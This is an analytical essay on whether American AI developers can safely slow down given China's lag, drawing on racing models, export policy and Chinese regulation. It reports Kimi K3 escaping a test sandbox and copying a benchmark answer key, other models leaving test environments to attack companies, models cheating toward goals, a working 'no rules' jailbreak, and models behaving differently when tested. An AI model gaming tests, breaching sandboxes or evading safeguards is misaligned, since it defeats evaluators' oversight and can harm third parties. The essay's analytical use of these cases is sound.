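If a delay raises the chance of losing the lead by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2, going ahead is right only if losing the lead is more than a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but anyone who asserts premise 4 implicitly relies on estimates like them. Someone can think Chinese leadership in AI would be terrible and still favour a delay, if it is short enough to add almost nothing to the chance of losing the lead.

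The best argument for going ahead is that holding back might not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because less careful developers could take the lead. In that case, *b* could be zero or even negative. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That test measures misuse and is weak evidence of whether a developer would lose control of its AI. The argument also applies only once Chinese developers have taken the lead, so it does not count against a delay too short for them to catch up.

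Going ahead has strategic dangers too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three risks of racing: that the rival wins anyway, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of the AI. A government that expected its rival's AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons might be quicker to attack in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could overcome the available countermeasures, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear that it could do so might be dangerous in itself. A very large American lead could therefore increase the risk of war, a possibility that most versions of premise 4 leave out.

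### A race between two teams

Some researchers have modeled these trade-offs mathematically. The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

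Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win and expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It can also win itself by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then the probability that its AI is safe. Cutting safety pays if

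*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ / *e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ / *e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*, without giving the follower a reason to choose a lower one. The table shows the resulting probability of disaster.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

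In this model, a lead of 1 is just long enough to complete all the safety work. If that work took 12 extra months, a six-month lead would be 0.5. With that lead, the leader could make its project completely safe at an enmity of 0.5, but would cut its safety work by half at an enmity of 1.

The model partly supports Anthropic's claim that a neck-and-neck race discourages caution, since a bigger lead reduces the danger in every column where it isn't already zero. Lower enmity also reduces the danger, without any change in technology. Knowing a rival's capability can increase it. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's both choose a safety of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. When both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams with similar capabilities cut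 safety the most.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms facing a common danger repeatedly choose how fast to advance. The firms can race indefinitely when the danger is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other is holding back. So information that tempts rivals to cut corners in a single contest may help them hold back in a longer one, which supports Amodei's wish for embedded evaluators.

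The preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that The New Indian Express describes fits the two countries' situation more closely. Its two players differ in capability, and it accounts for the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is any prize. Four situations can result: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up.

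The New Indian Express says Amodei's essay assumes this last case and tries to solve it with export controls. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse. A smaller supply of chips doesn't change that view, though it could still slow a follower that wants to sprint.

### How much of the race is commercial

Gan's November 2026 paper models a race between rival companies that becomes dangerous even without a foreign competitor. In the model, three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and try to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any one of them harms all three, but a developer that reaches the goal earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

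| | Racing | Common rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the final stage | 18 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

The developers race because each gains from being first and bears only part of the danger it creates. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 8.3% in Gan's units. A developer that ignored the prize for being first would slow down, because it would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.75%. The chance of winning that prize accounts for the gap between the two figures.

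Gan's figures of 18 months and 75% describe a scenario, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong in reality. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no level of competition in the model makes the developers choose to spend half.

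The common rule is also much stricter than it sounds, and is closer to a halt than to Amodei's pacing. Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, taking 69 months means spending about 0.06% of compute on capability research, compared with 50% in the race.

Some of the results of Gan's model are more useful than its exact numbers. When one developer adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow down only partly, and the danger falls much less than it would under a common rule. By itself, requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

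If every developer published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. An American government worried about China would be unlikely to choose immediate publication as a remedy.

### An American story about China

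Critics of the race argument question whether the two countries are racing at all. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on research its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, and two others. It traces American fears to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began using those fears. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win the "AI War".

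According to Transformer, companies have used the threat of China taking the lead to ask for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Transformer accepts that some people who make this argument have sincere and legitimate concerns, but argues that it may rest on a misreading of China's aims.

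The companies' interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they don't make the claims false. The measured lag is the same no matter who profits from citing it, and China wrote the 2017 plan itself. The critique is stronger against the assumption that Beijing wants to reach superintelligence first and will accept almost any risk to do it. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to run such a race.

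The argument could still become true because people believe it. Rendall and colleagues describe the danger of a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself frighten another into doing the same, leaving both less safe. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at most mental work. A Chinese official who read that recommendation would have a reason to propose a similar programme. Even Amodei's call to slow down looked hostile from Beijing because it came with chip controls. The state newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto.

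In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, such beliefs raise enmity. With a lead of 0.5, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the probability of disaster from zero to 50%, even though neither team's capability changes. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter corresponds to an enmity close to 1. Officials who talk this way give both sides more to lose by being cautious.

### How large a lead would be enough

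Qian raises a simpler objection. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could feel comfortable slowing down, but none had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough. The policies they supported implied that a bigger lead was always better.

Qian argues that frontier models are only part of what makes people anxious about China. When someone points out that Chinese models are behind, the discussion moves to China's electricity, talent or data, or to how quickly its factories adopt AI. Qian calls these arguments together the "but China" bundle. Because the bundle has no single measure, people can accept that the lead over China has grown in one area without changing their minds about slowing down.

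Anthropic comes closest to naming a figure, saying in its paper that tighter controls on chips and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it calls enormously advantageous. Anthropic doesn't promise to slow down once the lead is that long, but the figure matches the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. If American companies spent the whole lead on that work and China didn't slow down, China would roughly catch up.

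In the two-team example in *Racing to the Precipice*, the lead that allows full safety is the time the safety work takes multiplied by enmity, a measure of how bad a team considers its rival's victory compared with a disaster. If the work takes a year, a team that considers the two equally bad needs a 12-month lead. A team that considers its rival's victory half as bad needs six months, about what the United States has now. People who agree about the measured lag can therefore disagree about whether it is long enough, because they differ on how bad a Chinese lead would be.

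The usual reply is that nobody knows how powerful AI will become, so the United States should err on the side of staying ahead. Astral Codex Ten agrees that the more important AI turns out to be, the more it matters who gets it first, but thinks safety measures would cause too short a delay to decide the outcome. The reply is right that even a small chance of lasting domination by a hostile government is worth sacrifices to prevent. Measurements of China's lag can also be off by months, and they would miss a secret project.

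But the same uncertainty makes going ahead more dangerous. An AI powerful enough to give one country lasting control over others would also be very hard for that country to control, and Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would manage it. Someone who expects AI to be that powerful has to worry about losing control of it as well as about China getting it first.

Caution about losing the lead is therefore a good reason to keep some of it in reserve, improve security and stay able to speed up again quickly. If the measured lead is six and a half months and the reserve is three months, roughly the width of Epoch's error range for DeepSeek V4 Pro, American developers could still spend three and a half months on safety. Someone who cannot say how large the reserve should be is treating every lead as too short, so their argument does not depend on how far behind Chinese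 models are.

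## Whether Chinese developers and Beijing would hold back

The argument's second premise is that Chinese developers will not hold back if American ones do. Whether that is true depends on about a dozen companies and a government that can overrule them. The companies have shown little restraint so far, with one recent exception. The government already delays some models, though mainly to control political content.

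### What the companies do with finished models

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they keep a finished model before releasing it. ChinaTalk allows two months for American companies to use their models internally before release, which makes sense only if Chinese companies wait less. Chinese companies have good reason to hurry. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth in about two months, so spending that time on extra safety testing would have made its launch unremarkable.

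Publishing the weights has brought these companies many users abroad. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Teams from Japan to Africa build on them, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A company that stopped publishing would probably lose many of these users to a rival that kept publishing.

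Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that most AI policy depends on a few companies controlling how people use powerful models, which they can't do once the weights are published. He expects the spread of models like K3 to cause both a boom in entrepreneurship and harms that nobody can foresee.

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. ByteDance sells its main Doubao models as a service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max in November. Both probably had commercial reasons, but they can at least withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

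MiniMax is the clearest case of a Chinese company restricting a model for safety. It weakened the hacking abilities of M4's public version, limited the Cyber edition to approved institutions, and held back the weights for review. The first two restrictions made M4 less useful to paying customers, and MiniMax accepted them while it was losing ground to its Chinese rivals. Holding back the weights is weaker evidence of caution, because it could also let MiniMax sell access to M4 for a few weeks before other companies can host it.

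### Kimi K3's safeguards and the open sandbox

Moonshot was less cautious with K3. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to build exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. Moonshot published the weights four days later, on the date it had promised.

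Moonshot had a reasonable case for publishing anyway. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, and four publicly available closed models had already completed the same simulated attack. Better safeguards would mainly have restrained people using Moonshot's own service, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The two institutes also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so their report doesn't show how often each country's models refuse such requests. Still, Moonshot had a public warning from two governments' testers and a few days to postpone the release, and it kept to its schedule.

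In early August, Frontier Security, an American start-up, reported that K3 had got out of a sandbox during a test of its ability to defend computer systems. According to the company's account, retold in The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the sandbox's outgoing internet connection was open by mistake. K3 probed its surroundings and found that it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution instead of working it out, but it didn't break into anyone's systems.

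Frontier ran the test itself with free software from UK AISI (Insurance Journal, 2026), so K3 did not escape from a British government facility, though some summaries implied that it had. Frontier blamed the software's default settings. UK AISI called Frontier's claims inaccurate and irresponsible and said that users have to configure the software for their own needs. Frontier replied that it had changed nothing, according to the Chinese article *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since a default setting can be unsuitable for a test that needs isolation.

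The incident doesn't support the claim by Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, that the lack of guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model". K3 used a connection that was already open, and UK AISI and CAISI had just found it far behind at actual hacking. The incident is also little evidence about Chinese models in particular, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had left their test environments and attacked real companies in the weeks before. UK AISI research published in July showed that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal, and Chatham House concludes that it matters little where a model was built.

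Frontier had a better argument about availability. Anyone can download K3, while the American models were either unreleased or running with their safeguards deliberately lowered.

Safeguards also vary among Chinese companies. The testing firm Neo Research found that an old prompt telling the model to act as if it had no rules still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. Neo Research's co-founder, Clement Neo, said that Western developers had invested more in alignment research, while Chinese developers had concentrated on capability benchmarks. His comment fits Anthropic's count, in which few leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations by 2025.

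### What Beijing wants from AI

Chan told Congress that China's government does not aim to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), though American officials often assume it does. AGI is usually defined as AI that matches people at most mental work. Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research, education and government, and they designed both the 2017 national plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative for that purpose. When Xi Jinping led a Communist Party Politburo session on AI in April 2025, he stressed practical applications and self-reliance.

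China's spending fits this description. Robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world are a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI. China's military and security agencies also want AI for attack and defence, and they could pursue this without mentioning it in an industrial plan.

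Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips is the most informative evidence, because it meant giving up chips China could have used. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world would probably have taken every chip it could get.

A government preparing for a long race might also have refused American chips if it thought depending on them would be fatal later. Chan compares China's drive for its own semiconductor supply chain to the Manhattan Project. He attributes the country's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to its shortage of compute and money, so those priorities could change when the shortage eases. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Evidence from 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to what Beijing will want in 2029.

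According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. This is compatible with Rendall and colleagues' view that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, because a government can hope to catch up without being willing to take extreme risks to do it.

### Rules that already delay releases

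In June, Amodei asked the American government to take a power over releases that Chinese regulators already have. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Most of the risks it lists concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights.

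A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards, and better questions wouldn't remove this weakness in the checks. MEXC notes that the Chinese process rests on the assumption that this won't happen.

The 2023 measures exempt research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they can delay a chatbot's release but don't slow training or internal use. In the terms used for American companies, they can enforce withholding but not pacing. Regulators could use the same procedure to test for dangerous capabilities, which would be much quicker than creating a new one.

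China has several documents on the more extreme dangers:

- In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety and to be open about the results.
- In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for tighter controls, and "red lines", at which a developer should suspend deployment or development. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that copies itself.
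- In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which discusses loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The red lines are the closest thing in China to a commitment to stop. But the Shanghai laboratory isn't one of the leading developers, and none of the three documents is legally binding on companies. Few of the leading companies have published safety results since 2024, so the voluntary commitments have had little visible effect on openness about safety.

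Beijing also seems content with open weights. Beijing's city government celebrated K3 as the world's largest open-source model, and MiniMax still planned in December to publish M4's weights, which suggests that no general ban was in force. Restricting open weights would reduce the influence Beijing gains abroad when companies build on Chinese models. It would also be Beijing's most useful available safety measure, because publication is the one step that no later rule can undo.

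### From Amodei's essay to the Shenzhen summit

Global Times dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as an attempt to hold China back. A Chinese official might reasonably think it makes little difference whether an American company wants a longer lead so that it can be careful or just wants to stay ahead.

The Chinese government was more willing to talk with the United States about AI than its newspaper was. On 24 September, the Commerce Ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's visit to Washington that week led to a formal agreement to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

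The two governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

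The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and to set up direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

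The meeting's main result on AI concerned weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the description of the new agreement comes from an American official in a television interview. In Xinhua's account, Xi said more generally that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

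None of the reported results limits how either country trains or releases models. The Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the dialogue met separately from the leaders. Two days before the summit, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

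Before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan gave the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information, since a full incident report could also reveal what a company's unreleased model can do.

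At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position as long as Washington refuses, and it suits China because China is behind. But a Chinese official who wanted to argue that the Americans will never hold back could easily find American statements to quote.

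### Overtaking or following

Two interpretations fit most of these facts. One is that China is trying to overtake the United States and would use an American slowdown to do it. The other is that Chinese companies are following the leaders for commercial reasons, the government cares more about factories than superintelligence, and China might slow down too if the United States did.

An observation helps to show whether Beijing is racing only if it is more likely in one case than the other. Suppose someone starts with even odds and thinks Beijing was twice as likely to turn down the H200 if it was not racing. The refusal should then raise their probability that Beijing is not racing from 50% to 67%. Xi's remarks about human control should hardly change anyone's mind, because a leader who was racing would say the same.

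Releasing open weights is poor evidence that Chinese developers are cautious, but it is good evidence that China is not in a national sprint to superintelligence. A country in such a sprint would be unlikely to give its rival its best models and detailed technical reports. However, a follower loses less by publishing than a leader would, so the policy might not survive if a Chinese company took first place.

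The table lists observations that would separate the two readings.

| What to watch | If China means to overtake | If it is following and might reciprocate | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Beijing gathers them for a few very large training runs | companies use them for many products and services | Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 |
| The strongest models | companies keep them secret and use them for research | companies keep selling or publishing them | most leading companies publish; Alibaba sells its best model as a service |
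| A model found to be dangerous | its developer publishes it on schedule | its developer delays it or keeps it closed | Moonshot published K3 on schedule; MiniMax is reviewing M4 |
| Rules before release | content checks only | compulsory tests for hacking, weapons and loss of control | content checks and voluntary frameworks |
| Incident channel | Beijing reports nothing of substance | Beijing reports accidents at its own companies | neither government has published a threshold |
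| A long American pause | Chinese companies start larger training runs | Chinese training slows or stays the same | no test yet |

On this evidence, China's behaviour in 2026 looks more like following the leader than an all-out race. That is only part of what the second reading claims. A company that follows without trying to win still keeps training while the leader waits, and the examples of Chinese restraint all concern releases. Nothing MiniMax did with M4 slowed the growth of capabilities. So the premise that the companies won't slow down by themselves is probably correct.

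It is unclear whether Beijing would make Chinese developers slow down as part of an agreement, because Washington hasn't proposed one. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". An American government that wanted slower Chinese training could therefore offer not to tighten the controls further, but it would give up some of the measures that Amodei relies on to keep the lead.

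Any such agreement would need checking. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Open weights help a little, because American testers can examine a published Chinese model as closely as they like. Chinese testers, however, can use most American models only through a service. Neither country can inspect the other's unreleased models, which matter most for pacing.

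The exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent described would be an easy place to start. The United States could propose that both governments require the same hacking tests before a company publishes or sells a frontier model, and that each tell the other when a model fails. MiniMax has already accepted a roughly similar review for M4, so it would be hard to explain a refusal from Beijing by the burden on Chinese companies.

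## What a delay by US developers would do to the lead

American developers could hold back by releasing finished models later or by slowing development. The third premise of the argument, that the United States would lose its lead by holding back, does not distinguish between the two. Amodei's warning that China will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead applies only to slowing development.

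In December 2026, ChinaTalk concluded that the American lead would survive a slowdown better than many people think. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would slow down somewhat too. If the US government limited American companies' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research, ChinaTalk expects the US would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it. If companies kept building but held new models back longer for safety tests, it expects the true lead to stay the same or even grow.

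### A six-month delay in numbers

Epoch AI measured an average release lag of seven months, and ChinaTalk estimates that American companies keep finished models internal for two months. If Chinese companies release their models as soon as they finish them, adding the two gives a development lag of nine months.

If American companies now delay releases by six months, the effect on their lead depends on how much Chinese progress relies on new American releases. This dependence, *d*, is 0 if Chinese developers advance just as fast without those releases, and 1 if every month of American delay delays them by a month.

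- After a six-month release delay, American companies finish their models on the same dates as before and Chinese companies finish theirs 6*d* months later. The development lag is 9 + 6*d*. American companies now hold each model for eight months, so the release lag is 1 + 6*d*.
- After a six-month slowdown in development, American companies finish six months later and Chinese companies 6*d* months later. The development lag is 3 + 6*d*. American companies still hold each model for two months, so the release lag is again 1 + 6*d*.

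| Dependence on American releases | Development lag after a release delay | Development lag after slower development | Release lag in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Half | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Full | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that all American developers delay together once and then return to their old speed, that nobody steals a model, and that enough time has passed for the delay to have its full effect on Chinese companies.

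The release lag is the same in both cases, so public rankings can't show which has happened. If Chinese progress didn't depend on American releases at all, Chinese models would appear one month behind either way. But after a release delay, American companies would still have models nine months ahead of anything in China.

A long enough slowdown in US development would erase the lead. If China's progress did not depend on US progress, that would take nine months. With half dependence, it would take 18 months, because every two months of US delay would also delay China by one month. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. With half dependence, a one-year delay would leave the United States three months ahead, and a two-year delay would put China ahead.

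### How much Chinese developers depend on American releases

ChinaTalk reasons that if following is worth about six months of progress, holding models back for another six months takes away roughly six months of fresh material. This estimate assumes that Chinese developers depend almost fully on US releases, and it is probably too high. They can lose at most what they gain from following. If the Institute for Progress (IFP) is right that they would be about 13 months behind without it, a release delay of any length could add no more than four months to their nine-month lag.

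With that limit, a six-month release delay would produce a development lag of 9 to 13 months, and a six-month slowdown in development would produce a lag of 3 to 7 months. Under ChinaTalk's higher estimate of the benefit of following, the development lag could grow to 15 or 16 months, including the internal hold.

The timing of Chinese releases is weak evidence that Chinese developers depend on American ones. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents appear roughly four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model with new abilities. The same lag would appear if developers in both countries were working towards the same goals and those in China had fewer chips. ByteDance's experience is better evidence, since its founder admitted that the company was falling behind without distillation. But ByteDance gave up only distillation. It could still read papers, hire people and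 see what American products did.

A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT hadn't convinced DeepSeek's chief executive that language models were a good bet. A company that withholds a model but announces what it can do still shows rivals that similar work may be a good bet.

Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test of the effect of a delay, because Anthropic announced it in April 2026 without putting it on general sale. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Z.ai said China would match it before the end of the year, and that the American think tank IAPS expected a match in February 2027. The IAPS date is a forecast, and it falls ten months after the announcement, only a month longer than the ordinary development lag in the example. It therefore does not show that withholding Mythos slowed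 Chinese developers much.

ChinaTalk explains that selling models while hiding their reasoning would give American companies only some of the benefits of a delay. When a programmer uses Claude through its API, Claude's requests to edit files and run tests remain visible. A rival can record these actions, run the finished code to check it, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions.

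Withholding a model prevents these records from being created, as long as nobody outside the company can use it. A release to selected customers is less secure. Grey-market resellers in China provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of them sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. A few dishonest customers could do the same with a restricted model.

Chinese developers could also become less dependent on American ones during a long delay. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can keep up with the boat but never overtake it. It also warns that American companies may regret cutting the rope if Chinese ones then learn to reach the frontier by themselves. ByteDance can afford to try because it has other sources of revenue. A six-month delay probably wouldn't persuade many others to do the same, but a delay of several years might.

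### Slowing development by limiting compute

A limit on compute would slow American developers by less than its size suggests because, as ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability requires several times as much compute as the last. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as IFP's estimate implies, giving up half their compute would set American developers back 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 13, or about 3.2 months. To fall six months behind their old schedule, they would have to give up about 72% of it.

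Gan's model gives a similar result for a period when AI is already speeding up research. Cutting the share of compute spent on capability research from a half to a quarter lengthens the race only from 18 months to 22.1 months. The cut slows progress at a given capability by 29%, because Gan assumes that speed depends on the square root of compute. Developers also double their total number of chips every six months, so a slower developer has more chips when it reaches each later stage.

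Gan's formula for the arrival time *T* in months, when developers spend a share *x* of their compute on capability research, is

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Gan's model gives 26.6 months if developers spend an eighth of their compute on research and 33.1 months if they spend a twentieth. A 90% cut would therefore delay developers by 15 months, more than the whole lead in the example. These results rely on assumptions, not measurements, but the effect of growing compute is realistic. In the model, the compute taken from capability research goes to serving customers, so this kind of limit wouldn't necessarily reduce a company's revenue.

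Qian points out that a slowdown of a few months wouldn't let China build up its own compute, because China would still be short of advanced chips and memory. If the slowdown lasted several years, the 16 to 1 ratio might no longer hold.

Most safety laws would shorten the lead much less than any of these limits. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the tests in recent American bills would cost a company about $25 million, or 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies suggested 1%, including staff, complexity and delays. Outside audits and checks on where chips are located might add another 1%. A 2% increase in cost would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. At the essay's rate of one to two years per factor of ten, that is three to six days of lead. But a law that made companies wait a month before release would delay the release by a month, however little the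 tests cost.

### Theft during a longer hold

Keeping a finished model secret for longer gives spies more time to steal it before release. In the example, someone who stole the weights on the day an American company finished training would have the model eight months before the public, instead of two. For that model, the development lag would fall to almost nothing.

It is less clear that the delay would make theft more likely. A closed model's weights are still worth stealing after it goes on sale, and selling it usually means running copies in more data centres. With half dependence, a six-month release delay increases the development lag by three months, from nine to 12. If theft were otherwise impossible, the delay would have to create a 25% chance of losing the whole lead to cancel that gain on average (12 × 0.75 = 9). A company with poor security might run that much risk, so it has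 good reason to improve security before holding a model back longer.

### Revenue and customers

Customers choose among the models they can buy, so the commercial cost of a delay depends on the release lag. In the example, that lag falls to between one and seven months. Axios argued in July that a near-frontier model as cheap as Kimi K3 put pressure on American companies' prices and valuations, and on the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This pressure would grow if American companies kept their best models off the market, and they might then buy fewer chips for the next generation of models.

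However, a moderate loss of revenue would not shorten the lead much. Suppose that a release delay reduced American developers' revenue by a fifth and they cut their compute by the same proportion. At 13-fold growth a year, that would set them back about one month. With half dependence, the release delay would still lengthen the development lag by two months overall. A loss of investors' confidence could be worse, because much of the spending on data centres depends on expected profits.

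American companies are also short of computing power. Amazon says it won't have enough to meet customers' demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours. A company that can already sell everything its chips can produce loses less by selling an older model for another six months, though it would still lose the higher price that a better model might command.

Developers switch models readily. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, were Chinese. By August, Chinese companies had built seven of the top ten, according to a Mozilla study covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

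Heavy use doesn't necessarily bring in much money. The same article cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed models earned 96% of the model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That was about a year before the August ranking, so the share may have fallen since. OpenRouter's users are also unusually willing to switch models, because the service is designed to make that easy. Most large companies would probably switch more slowly.

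Evidence from the 18 months after DeepSeek released R1 supports this. According to Taboga, use of Chinese and open-weight models rose sharply, but use of closed models also kept growing and demand for AI chips did not fall. He argues that customers buy a whole service, not just a model. They may already have the model inside other software they use, have built their own systems around it, or trust the supplier's contracts. Market growth could still have hidden some lost customers, though, and American companies were releasing new models throughout those months.

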